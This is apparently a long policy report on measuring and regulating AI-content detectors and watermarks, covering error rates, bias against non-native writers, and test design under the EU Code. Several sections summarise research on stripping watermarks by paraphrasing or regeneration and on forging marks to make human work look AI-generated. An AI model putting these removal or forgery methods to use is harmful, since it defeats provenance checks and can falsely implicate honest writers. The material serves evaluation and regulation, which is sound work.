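The commercial versions date from December 2024, and companies have updated them since. Generators have also improved, so the figures are best read as evidence of how far results can fall outside the laboratory. Later work suggests the same for images. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a paper by builders of a detection system, describes Chameleon, a test set of AI images chosen because they fool people, on which leading detectors perform little better than chance.

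### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

The best-known evidence of unequal errors is a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which detectors wrongly flagged most of the English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Chinese students had written the essays for a language exam, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). The same detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

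The likely cause was vocabulary. Many detectors of that time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT change the wording of essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that false positives fell sharply when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the non-native essays and rose when it simplified the vocabulary of the American ones.

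Later tests of commercial tools mostly find that the gap has closed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that GPTZero, to which the researchers had free access, had a very low false positive rate on applications from before ChatGPT. The rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who took an English test. In the 2025 cycle, the tool flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If the error rates are equal, the difference reflects greater AI use among international applicants.

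Vendors report similar results. Pangram, which competes with Turnitin, reports that Turnitin's detector wrongly flags 1.4% of longer texts by non-native writers and 1.3% of those by native writers, and that its own rates on the same data are 0.02% and zero. Pangram also notes that GPTZero claims a 1.1% false positive rate on the essays from the 2023 experiment, with a further 6.6% classed as "Possible AI content". A university that opened an inquiry in both cases would investigate about one in 13 of those writers.

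Free detectors have not closed the gap so clearly. Park and colleagues studied two versions of 135,389 manuscripts, the author's original and one that a native-speaking editor had revised. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate on the older manuscripts from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. The content and the author stayed the same, so these detectors respond to language editing as well as to whether a human or AI wrote the text. The study has no native writers for comparison, so it cannot directly measure bias between native and non-native writers. One of its authors works at Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the data.

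There is little evidence on other groups. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After they cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small. The detector is obsolete, and the researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum they posted in. For images, Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour, but the detectors made so many errors overall that a difference would have been hard to find.

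A detector's overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a minority of writers. Suppose 5% of a university's students write in a style that a detector wrongly flags 10% of the time, and its false positive rate for everyone else is 0.1%. The overall rate is about 0.6%, which would satisfy a 1% limit. To protect those students, a statutory limit has to apply to each group separately, and testers need enough texts from each group to measure its rate.

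### The false positive rate of a text watermark

A secret key determines which words a watermark favors, so a writer's style has little effect on the decoder's result. The designer can therefore calculate the false positive rate from probability theory before testing any text.

Many schemes use a smaller green list than the half-and-half version described earlier. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, unmarked text should land on green a quarter of the time, and the score becomes

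z = (G − 0.25T) ÷ √(0.1875T)

where G is the number of green tokens among T tokens. The 0.1875 is 0.25 × 0.75, the variance that chance produces per token. With a decision threshold of 4, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

A short text needs a much higher share of green tokens than a long one to reach that threshold. The last two columns below show the detection rate if the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 40% or 50%. The false positive rates are exact binomial results.

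| Tokens | Green expected by chance | Green needed for z ≥ 4 | False positives per 100,000 | Caught at 40% green | Caught at 50% green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 12 | 10% | 56% |
| 100 | 25 | 43 | 6 | 30% | 93% |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 6 | 79% | over 99.9% |

A 200-token text needs only 37.5% green tokens to be flagged as watermarked, compared with 50% for a 50-token text. This is why the EU Code exempts texts below 200 tokens, though the cutoff is a compromise because nothing changes abruptly at that length. A looser threshold would help detect short texts. With a false positive rate just under 1%, the decoder would catch about 44% of 50-token watermarked passages that average 40% green tokens, and about 98% of 200-token ones.

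Real watermarks can be weaker than this example. OpenAI's decoder has an 80% detection rate at that length, so a requirement to catch 95% of watermarked text at 200 tokens would rule out a system that a major company has deployed.

The table also shows the first way a theoretical false positive rate can be wrong. The bell curve is a poor approximation for short texts and rare events. At 50 tokens, the exact rate is about four times the theoretical 3 in 100,000. A designer can fix this by using the binomial formula.

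Repetition is a bigger problem because the formula assumes that each token is an independent draw. In common schemes the preceding words determine which tokens are green, so a phrase that occurs twice gets the same colours twice. Suppose a 200-token form letter contains 100 distinct draws, each of which occurs twice. It reaches 75 green tokens if at least 38 of the 100 draws are green, which happens by chance in about 0.27% of such letters, roughly 45 times the rate for text without repetition. The extra false positives would mainly affect people who write contracts, lists and standard letters. Scoring each repeated phrase only once removes most of them.

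Most image watermarks, including SynthID, have no formula for the false-positive rate, so engineers have to set the threshold from the scores of unmarked images. Whether the decoder meets its target rate then depends on the sample of images they used, as the *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* benchmark showed. A provider that quotes a theoretical rate for text, or a target rate for images, should therefore also have to report how many unmarked items its decoder flagged.

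## How far detection falls when content is edited or attacked

Most of the error rates above apply to content as it left the generator. By the time anyone checks a suspicious picture, a phone has usually compressed it, a platform has resized it, and someone may have cropped it or taken a screenshot. These changes barely affect some tools but make others nearly useless. Deliberately removing marks reduces detection more, and forging them produces false positives that no decision threshold controls.

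### Compression, resizing and rewording

*Seeing the Edit* (2026) tested forensic detectors on 1,950 AI-edited images and 1,950 photographs. The table gives the AUC for two detectors, VB and a version of TruFor that the researchers trained further for this task.

| Processing | TruFor | VB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.931 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 0.980 | 0.880 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 0.959 | 0.803 |
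| Crop to 80% of each side | 0.981 | 0.843 |
| Each side reduced to 75% | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Each side reduced to 50% | 0.726 | 0.755 |

TruFor performs better in every row except the last. A buyer who tested both tools on full-size images would choose the worse one for a platform that halves the size of its uploads. The same paper tested detection of the faint trace that Google's Nano-Banana editor leaves in images. In that test, TruFor's AUC fell from 0.824 on unprocessed files to 0.509 after each side was reduced to a quarter of its length.

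Watermarks can survive such changes much better, because their designers train them to. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common transformations to 10,000 watermarked photographs and set each decoder's threshold for an average false positive rate of 0.1% on the harshest versions. SynthID-O is the variant of Google's watermark for outside partners, and the other three are published research systems.

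| Watermark | Detected, unaltered | Detected, random strength | Detected, harshest settings | Detected, several changes combined at harshest settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 100% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98% |
| WAM | 100% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 99.98% | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 72% | 67% | 27% |

Detection looks perfect for all four systems on unaltered images, so a test limited to those images could not tell the systems apart. Google ran the comparison and chose the transformations itself, which is a reason for some caution about the gap. There is also a tradeoff between robustness and image quality. StegaStamp resists noise and compression very well but left visible flaws more often than any other system in the study.

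Text loses its watermark when someone changes the words. In schemes where the preceding word determines the green list, replacing one word also randomises the colour of the next, so replacing a quarter of the words at random removes the watermark signal from about 44% of the words. The table shows the effect on the red/green decoder with red and green lists of equal size, 70% green words in watermarked text and a false positive rate just under 1%.

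| Words replaced | Detected, 100-word text | Detected, 400-word text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 7% | 36% |

Longer texts can be edited a good deal and still be detected, but only up to a point. OpenAI's deployed watermark is weaker to begin with, and Rijo reports that its detection rate drops to 17% after 25% of the words are changed. Translation replaces every word, so a red/green decoder would flag a translated text about as often as an unwatermarked one.

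### Platforms that remove the metadata

Signed metadata is lost all at once rather than gradually, and converting a file to another format or uploading it can remove the metadata. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a video from OpenAI's Sora, with valid Content Credentials, on eight large platforms, and all eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube gave any notice that the video was not real, in a description that viewers have to open.

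A platform can read a record before deleting it, so the audience may still see a label. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a news outlet, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Andy Parsons of Adobe told the outlet that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Two audits from 2026 found higher rates on most platforms:

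| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Maastricht and St. Gallen researchers, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The September figures come from *Drowning in AI Slop*, for which Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten generators. One file moves Instagram's score by six points, and the March audit used only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, so comparing the columns does not reliably show what changed between March and September.

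Missing marks explain only a few of the failures. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal, and platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads of those files, or 65%. Recognition depended on the combination of generator and platform. Every platform labelled the files from Google's Gemini, while TikTok labelled none of OpenAI's. IPTC, the press standards body that defines the metadata field Meta uses, reports that in the March audit Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

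Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts wherever the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers could read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. NIST had recommended combining robust watermarks with signed metadata because the watermark is likely to survive sharing across platforms, while the metadata contains more information for anyone who still receives it.

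The EU Code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, lets providers report a combined miss rate for metadata and watermarks. For copies downloaded from a platform that strips the metadata, the combined rate equals the watermark's miss rate. The Code commits signatories to make best efforts to keep metadata that is already on content fed into their AI systems, but signatories that run an online platform are only "encouraged" to preserve it there.

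A watermark that survives editing or attack is of little use to someone who can't find a checker that reads it. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public checkers from 13 companies that offer generative AI. Seven companies appeared to have none, and only one of the existing checkers recognised every image from its own company's tool.

Results are worse outside controlled uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also sampled public posts on topics such as war, floods and elections, and had experts judge which were deepfakes. Only 33% of the deepfakes carried a platform label, and they had a median of 160,000 views. Some may have come from tools that add no mark.

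### Deliberate removal

The NeurIPS machine learning conference hosted a contest in 2024 to remove watermarks from images. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, by Ding, An and colleagues, reports 298 teams and 2,722 submissions. The contest had two tracks, which gave teams different amounts of information about the watermarks. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the mark from at least 89% of the images while keeping the visual quality high. A decoder that detected the mark in every unedited image would have detected it in at most 11% of theirs. These teams had skill and time to spend, but once someone publishes a removal program, others can use it without that skill.

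*MarkNull* (2026) tested a commercial product, Google's SynthID, on 20 images. The watermark withstood one of the attacks but failed badly against the stronger ones. Twenty images are too few for a precise rate, because even 20 removals out of 20 would be compatible with a true removal rate of about 86%. The result does not conflict with Google's figure of 99.7% under the harshest ordinary processing, because Google measured performance when nobody is trying to remove the mark. A provider that reported only Google's figure under the heading "robustness" would be accurate but would cover only half of what Measure 3.3 covers.

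The best-known results for text date from 2023. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues used software to reword watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. A forensic detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output fell from 100% to 60%. Human raters gave 89% of the reworded passages high marks for grammar or text quality. Both the watermark and the detector now have successors, so these results are weak evidence about 2026 products, though Rijo's 17% suggests that watermarks on short texts are still easy to lose.

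Signatories of the Code agree that their terms of use will prohibit deliberate removal of metadata, and that they will not sell or promote tools for circumventing marks. Neither commitment binds the people who would remove the metadata or marks.

### Forged marks

Besides removing marks from AI content, attackers can make genuine work look AI-generated. In the 2023 experiments, Sadasivan and colleagues reduced a text watermark's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.013 by forging it. At 0.013, the decoder scores the human text above the watermarked text almost every time, so raising the decision threshold would discard correct detections before false ones. They also attacked detectors that search a company's log of its past output, and made these attribute human text to the AI system in 100% of attempts. They gave an honest student as an example of a victim. The Code allows such logging as an optional extra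 layer.

A watermark's calculated false positive rate does not account for forgery, because it covers only chance matches. Gowal and colleagues propose counting an image as marked only if it carries the right watermark and matches a stored fingerprint of something the company's system produced. This makes forgery harder but causes more misses, since companies can't keep every fingerprint forever. The Code calls for limited retention periods for logged output.

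Signed metadata resists alteration better, but it guarantees less than many users suppose. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the C2PA specifications make only two security claims. Software that follows them can detect tampering with the credential and changes to the parts of the file that the credential covers. Some parts of a file are not covered, and changing them leaves the credential valid.

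The two kinds of mark can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) studies AI-generated images that carry both the generator's watermark and signed metadata describing them as a person's edited work. Each layer passes its own check. A tool that reports a positive when either layer indicates AI generation would flag such an image correctly, but a user who looked only at the metadata would see a valid record of human work. The same rule would produce a false positive if the watermark were forged and the metadata came from a real camera. The Code leaves the provider to decide which layer takes precedence. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, treats such a disagreement as a reason for a person to investigate, which for a detection tool would mean reporting an inconclusive result.

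### The total variation bound

Better engineering can win back some of these losses, but there is a mathematical ceiling on what any forensic detector can do.

Take any collection of texts, and compare the probability that an AI system produces a text in that collection with the probability that a person does. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest such gap over all possible collections. It is 0 if AI and human writing follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The texts that a detector flags are one such collection. Its detection rate is the probability that an AI text falls inside, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human text does. The gap between the two therefore can't exceed TV:

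detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of AI texts, whoever builds it and however much data they have. Averaging this ceiling over every false positive rate from 0 to 1, and remembering that no detection rate can exceed 100%, gives the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues proved:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
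|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |
| 0.94 | 0.998 | 95% |

No detector could meet a statute that allowed 5% misses and 1% false positives if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI content were below 0.94, because the two error rates always add up to at least 1 − TV.

The bound holds for images and sound as well as text, and it explains why processing hurts detection. If the same operation, such as halving the size, is applied to both AI-made and genuine images, TV can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. Developers can retrain a detector on small images to use the remaining differences it was missing, but they cannot recover differences that the shrinking erased.

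How much the bound matters in practice depends on how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more capable models would imitate human writing more closely, so TV would shrink and detection would get harder. They supported this by calculating TV exactly for an artificial language and estimating it for four sizes of GPT-2, but acknowledged that TV is extremely difficult to estimate for real text.

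Measured error rates give a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, because a detector's detection rate minus its false positive rate can never exceed TV. Desai and colleagues' tests caught 97% of AI texts and flagged almost no human ones, which implies a TV of about 0.97 or more for texts like those. The predicted convergence has therefore not happened for text that a chatbot writes from a plain request. The theorem still holds, because only the assumption about the trend was wrong. It applies equally to one author's prose and a model's imitation of that author. Epoch AI found that imitation raised Pangram's miss rate from zero to 10%, which is consistent with a smaller TV, though a detector can also miss texts that a better one would catch.

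The pessimistic reading also doesn't apply to watermarked text, because watermarking deliberately makes AI text differ from human text. The total variation distance (TV) between the two can therefore be close to 1 even if a reader would notice nothing. Rewording the text lowers TV again.

### More samples from the same source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but dispute the conclusion. They argue that the bound applies to a single sample, while a checker often has many, such as the hundreds of posts on a social media account or the sentences in a long document. If the samples are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, provided the two distributions differ at all.

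For example, suppose a stylistic habit appears in 60% of an AI system's sentences and 40% of a person's. The total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.2 for one sentence. With 25 sentences, a detector that counts how many contain the habit can catch 27% of AI texts while keeping its false positive rate under 1%. With 100 sentences, it can catch about 94% at the same limit.

The amount of text needed for detection rises steeply as AI writing gets closer to human writing. In Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem, the number of samples needed to reach a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², so halving the difference between the two (TV) quadruples the number of samples needed. Teachers and courts often can't get enough suitable samples. A student hands in one essay, and an account may mix its owner's posts with generated ones. Samples from one person are also rarely independent. If someone's natural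 style resembles AI prose, each further page repeats the same error, and the larger collection makes a wrong verdict look more certain. The paper extends its results to dependent samples, but more text can't correct a detector that misclassifies a particular person's style.

So a rule could reasonably demand more accuracy for long documents and for whole accounts than for single short texts.

### Why a determined attacker can remove a watermark

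Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove an impossibility result about what they call strong watermarks. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without noticeably damaging quality. Under two assumptions, no such watermark can exist, even if the key and the decoder stay secret:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good an answer to the original request.
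- The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and that add up, over many repetitions, to a thorough wander through all the good answers.

A decoder with a low false positive rate can treat only a small share of all good answers as marked, so an attacker who can move freely among good answers will almost certainly end up at an unmarked one. In experiments with three text watermarks, average scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 to between 0.7 and 1.6, well below the decision threshold of 4 in the red/green example. GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts.

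To preserve quality, the altered output must answer the request as well as the original did, but it can say something different. That suits someone who needs any passable essay on a topic, but it is less useful to a forger who needs one exact picture, because far fewer outputs count as good. The first assumption is also weaker for specialised work that the attacker can't evaluate. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Their theorem doesn't establish how much time or money removal takes, so a watermark can still stop casual users.

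They contrast strong watermarks with weak ones, which resist only a well-specified set of changes. The theorem leaves weak watermarks alone.

### Naming the edits and the attacker

The same distinction applies to legal drafting. A law that requires a watermark to survive listed operations requires only a weak watermark, which companies can build and a laboratory can test, while a law that requires it to survive anything an attacker might do requires a strong one. California's phrase "extraordinarily difficult to remove" is closer to the second requirement, although it is limited by a condition of technical feasibility.

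Under Measure 3.3 of the EU Code, signatories promise robustness to a list of more than 20 ordinary operations. For malicious behaviour (copying, removal, regeneration and modification attacks on the marks), they promise only to assess resilience to threats that they select. Given the contest results and the theorem, it was sensible not to promise success against every attacker. A weakness of the list of ordinary operations is that it doesn't specify their strength, only that they may cause "varying degrees of distortion based on underlying parameter settings".

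| What happens to the content | Where the Code puts it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | Ordinary | TruFor's AUC falls from 0.991 to 0.959 |
| Each side reduced to 75% | Ordinary | TruFor's AUC falls to 0.949 |
| Each side reduced to 50% | Ordinary | TruFor's AUC falls to 0.726 |
| Repeated automatic rewording | Ordinary, as "paraphrasing" | A 2023 text watermark's detection falls from 99.3% to 9.7% |
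| Removal by the best contestants | Malicious | At least 89% of images lose their mark |
| Forgery | Malicious, as "copying" | A 2023 text watermark's AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.013 |

The second and third rows are the same operation on the Code's list, so a provider can choose the milder one for its test. "Paraphrasing" is even less specific, because it covers both rewording one sentence and using software to rewrite a whole essay several times. Read literally, the Code commits signatories to withstand that repeated rewriting as far as technically feasible, but the evidence suggests that many text watermarks cannot. "Screenshot" also needs a definition. *Authenticated Contradictions* simulates the damage from one round of sharing by shrinking the image to 75%, compressing it at JPEG quality 70 and enlarging it again, but another laboratory could reasonably choose other values.

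Neither list includes ordinary AI editing, though it is very common. For example, a user may ask a second company's AI editor to change the background of a watermarked picture, without thinking about the watermark. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* studies this case with eight watermark methods, five editors and four edit strengths, and makes no attempt to defeat the watermark. The Code mentions regeneration only as an attack. A provider could therefore leave ordinary AI editing out of its tests of typical processing and also decide that it isn't a plausible malicious threat.

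A usable limit on the processing a tool must withstand would specify the operations, their strengths and both error rates. For example, it might require a tool to detect 95% of marked images and wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked ones, both after JPEG compression at quality 50 or above and after resizing to no less than half the original width and height. The unmarked images have to go through the same processing, since compression can shift their scores too. A detector with an AUC of 0.726 at half size would fail, because meeting both rates requires an AUC of at least 0.94.

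A requirement that covers attacks has to describe the attacker. The two contest tracks differed in what contestants knew about the watermark, and Gowal and colleagues similarly distinguish between a decoder that a company keeps private, one that customers can query, and one that anybody can download. Each gives an attacker more information or access than the one before. EU and California law push providers towards the more exposed options by requiring them to let the public check content. The Code partly offsets this by encouraging rate limits and by allowing signatories to restrict text watermark detectors to verified experts for now.

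A limit could specify an attacker who can send, say, 100 files a day to the public checker, has no copy of the decoder or the key, and must keep the picture good enough to pass as the original. It would then need to cap both the share of marked files that lose their mark and, to protect honest photographers, the share of genuine files that acquire one.

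## Testing whether a tool meets a limit

A limit that specifies the content, the edits and both error rates still leaves open how to show that a tool complies. A test can only estimate those rates, because it covers a sample of the content the tool might check. The lower the error rate a law allows, the larger that sample has to be.

### How many genuine items a test needs

Suppose a law caps the false positive rate at 1%, and a laboratory runs a tool on n genuine items, meaning items that no AI made, without a single wrong flag. A tool that breaks the limit could also do this by luck. If its true false positive rate were exactly 1%, it would get each item right with probability 0.99 and all n of them with probability 0.99ⁿ, provided the items are independent. Proof at 95% confidence requires this probability to be at most 5%:

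0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The laboratory therefore needs 299 genuine items. As a rule of thumb, if the tool makes no errors in the test, the number of items needed is about 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many items.

A single wrong flag raises the number. The laboratory then has to ask how often a tool at the limit would make no errors or one error, and that combined probability has to be at most 5%:

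0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The table gives the number of genuine items needed for three limits.

| Limit on false positives | No wrong flags | One wrong flag | Two wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The laboratory has to fix the sample size before it sees any results. If it starts with 299 items and adds another 174 if it finds one error, a tool with a true error rate of 1% gets a second chance, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

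Few published tests are large enough to show that a tool meets a strict limit. Showing a false-positive rate of at most 0.05% takes about 6,000 genuine texts without an error. Desai and colleagues used more than that, but an error-free result on Epoch AI's 495 passages shows only that the rate is at most 0.6%.

The same calculation applies to misses, where limits are usually looser. Showing that a tool misses at most 5% of AI-made items requires testing 59 such items with no misses, or 93 with one miss. Most of the cost of a test therefore comes from collecting genuine items whose origin is certain.

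### A measured rate below the limit

A law that requires "a false positive rate of at most 1%" could mean that either the rate measured in the test or its upper confidence bound must be at most 1%. The upper bound is the highest true rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing as few errors as the test found. The choice greatly affects how often a test correctly fails a tool with a true rate of 1.5% and correctly passes one with a true rate of 0.5%.

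| Test | Wrong flags allowed | Bad tool (1.5%) passes | Good tool (0.5%) passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 items, measured rate | 3 | 34% | 93% |
| 300 items, upper bound | 0 | 1% | 22% |
| 3,000 items, measured rate | 30 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 items, upper bound | 20 | under 0.01% | 92% |

With 300 test items, judging tools by the measured rate passes a third of the bad ones, while judging them by the upper bound rejects most of the good ones. With 3,000 items, either rule works fairly well. The two rules give providers opposite incentives about test size, though. A provider with a poor tool does best with a tiny test under the measured-rate rule, since the bad tool would make no errors on 50 items 47% of the time. The upper-bound rule instead rewards a provider with a good tool for testing more.

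The burden of proof changes when an authority wants to fine a provider, because the authority has to show that the true rate is above 1%. On 300 items, that takes at least seven wrong flags. One to six prove neither compliance nor a breach. On 3,000 items, the undecided range is 21 to 39. A law with a numerical limit has to specify who loses in that range, and the outcome could reasonably differ between a rule for approving tools before release and a rule for punishing providers afterwards.

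### A separate sample for each language, group and format

The calculations assume that the items are independent. Epoch AI's 495 passages came from 99 authors, and if a detector treats all of one author's passages alike, the test amounts to 99 independent trials. A result with no errors would then show only that the error rate is at most 3%, five times the upper bound for 495 independent passages. A test of 10,000 photographs from a handful of cameras has the same weakness.

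Pooling also hides higher error rates in particular groups of texts. Suppose a laboratory tests a tool on 2,995 genuine texts spread evenly over the EU's 24 official languages and finds no errors. This shows that the average error rate is at most 0.1%, but each language has only about 125 texts, enough to show a rate of at most 2.4%. Showing a rate of at most 0.1% in every language would take 71,880 texts (24 × 2,995).

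Each added requirement also makes a good tool more likely to fail by chance. The good tool in the table above passes a 3,000-item test 92% of the time, but its chance of passing 24 such tests is only about 14%. Doubling the sample to 6,000 texts per language, or 144,000 in total, raises that chance to more than 95%. A rule that required proof for every combination of language, text length and writer's background would soon need more genuine material than anyone could collect, so requirements have to be limited to the groups where errors are most likely or do the most harm. For text detectors, measurements so far suggest these are short texts, languages other than English and people writing in a second language.

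False positives in signed metadata come from stolen keys and careless signers, so finding no errors in thousands of ordinary files proves very little. A tester learns more from a small set of deliberately faulty records, such as one with an untrusted certificate and one copied from another file.

### Who runs the test

The provider is best placed to run a large test because it has the decoder, knows what its own system generated, and can check millions of files with little effort. But it also has the most to gain from an easy test, and Measure 4.2 of the EU Code lets it use its own benchmarks for now.

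An accredited laboratory can put every vendor's tool through the same test, but vendors who choose and pay their laboratory may prefer a lenient one. A government can avoid that problem by testing the tools itself. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security already tests software that verifies people's identity remotely, and is extending the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. Government tests can be small, however. In the last round of a NIST pilot, people wrote only 180 of the 1,683 texts. If a detector made no errors on those 180, the test would have shown only that its false positive rate was at most 1.65%.

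An outside tester needs fewer items if it only has to catch false claims. Suppose a provider reports a false positive rate of 0.1% and an authority tests the tool on 300 genuine items of its own. Two or more wrong flags would occur only about 4% of the time if the reported rate were true, but 98% of the time if the true rate were 2%. A provider could therefore run the large test that proves compliance, and a regulator could check the result with a few hundred items that the provider has never seen.

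### Repeated attempts and secret test sets

Vendors who know the test items can train on them. Vendors can also tune a tool to a test without seeing the answers, by submitting many versions and keeping the one that scores best. A tool with a true false positive rate of 1.5% has about a 1% chance of making no errors on 300 genuine items. If a vendor submitted 47 such versions, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would make no errors would be about 40%. Versions of one tool tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure, but a vendor who sees the score after each attempt can also use it to improve the next version.

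*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which NIST sent teams short summaries of news articles, some written by people and some by AI, and the teams returned a score for each. One team made 47 entries in a single round. Detectors generally did better in each of the three rounds, which Iyer and colleagues take as a sign of progress. The scores may also have risen because each test set reused material from the one before, or because weaker teams dropped out. Only six of the eleven outside teams that entered detectors in the first round were still there in the third.

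For its next text challenge, NIST (2026) tightened the rules:

- Teams hand over their detector as a self-contained software package, which NIST runs on its own servers, by default with no network connection.
- The test texts stay secret during the evaluation, and NIST may never release all of them.
- NIST caps the number of submissions.
- Teams may not advertise their standing in the results.

These rules prevent most tuning to the test, because the software can't send the texts back to its maker. But many commercial detectors run only on the vendor's servers, and the vendor may not want to hand over the model. A vendor who fails also can't inspect the items it supposedly got wrong, some of which may be mislabeled. Publishing each test set once it goes out of use would let outsiders check the labels without helping anyone pass the current test.

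British officials have tried both reusable and fresh test sets. A Home Office unit called the Accelerated Capability Environment built a reusable "gold standard" dataset for testing vendors' detectors, according to Identity Week's *ACE leads the Deepfake Detection Challenge creating two million assets*. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework challenge aim to meet crisis* describes a four-day event in January 2026 where sixteen teams faced five live scenarios, each with its own dataset released at a different moment. A reusable set allows comparisons between years, but it becomes easier to tune to with each use. A fresh set avoids this problem, but a change in scores may only reflect harder or easier items. Testers can get some of both benefits by reusing a secret portion of the set and replacing the rest.

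### How often to renew the test

A test set also goes out of date as new generators appear. Iyer and colleagues report that in the last round of the NIST pilot, one detector had an AUC of 0.008 against summaries from one team's generator, far worse than guessing. Other detectors had an AUC above 0.99 against some generators. An average over all generators would hide such a failure, so test results should list each generator separately.

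If a forensic detector's test set is renewed only once a year, a popular new generator could go untested for months. A rule could instead require a new test within, say, 30 days of a generator reaching a certain number of users. New generators from other companies matter to a watermark decoder mainly as sources of false positives. The decoder's test set needs renewing when new editing tools or watermark-removal programs spread.

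Genuine items also become outdated as phones process photographs in new ways and people's writing changes. Most text that is certainly human dates from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and it resembles current writing a little less every year. A tester can commission new writing under supervision, but that is expensive, and Iyer and colleagues say the human and computing effort limits how far their own evaluation can grow.

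### Five thousand samples and no pass mark

ZFIDA's *Technical specification for financial applications of deepfake detection* (2024) describes a test precisely but sets no limit for tools to meet. ZFIDA is a fintech industry alliance in Beijing. The payments company Ant Group proposed the standard, and several large banks helped to draft it. It covers tools that check whether a face is fake when a customer opens an account, logs in or pays.

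The standard requires at least 5,000 real faces, and at least 5,000 fakes for each way of making them. Still images have five categories of fake: swapped faces, faces retouched by hand, faces with edited features such as age or hair colour, wholly generated faces, and faces made with two or more techniques. The standard also sets quotas for skin tone, age, lighting and camera movement. Dark, medium and light skin must each account for at least 30% of the faces.

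The main accuracy result comes from three steps:

1. The detector gives every real and fake item a risk score.
2. The tester decides what share of real faces should pass, for which the standard recommends 90%, and uses the score that produces this share as the decision threshold.
3. The tester applies that threshold to the fakes and reports the share caught.

This metric is the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, but the recommended false positive rate is 10%. At that rate, the tool wrongly flags 500 of 5,000 real faces. If one login in a thousand used a fake face, only about 1% of flags would be correct, even if the detector caught every fake. A bank may accept that if a flag only means asking the customer for a second photo, but such a flag would be a poor reason to freeze an account. A sample of 5,000 independent faces could support a much stricter test, since one wrong flag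 or none would show a false positive rate of at most 0.1%.

The procedure also sets the decision threshold on the same faces it uses for scoring, so it measures what a detector can do with a well-chosen threshold. The vendor may ship the detector with a different one, and a bank would have to measure the false positive rate again at the setting it uses.

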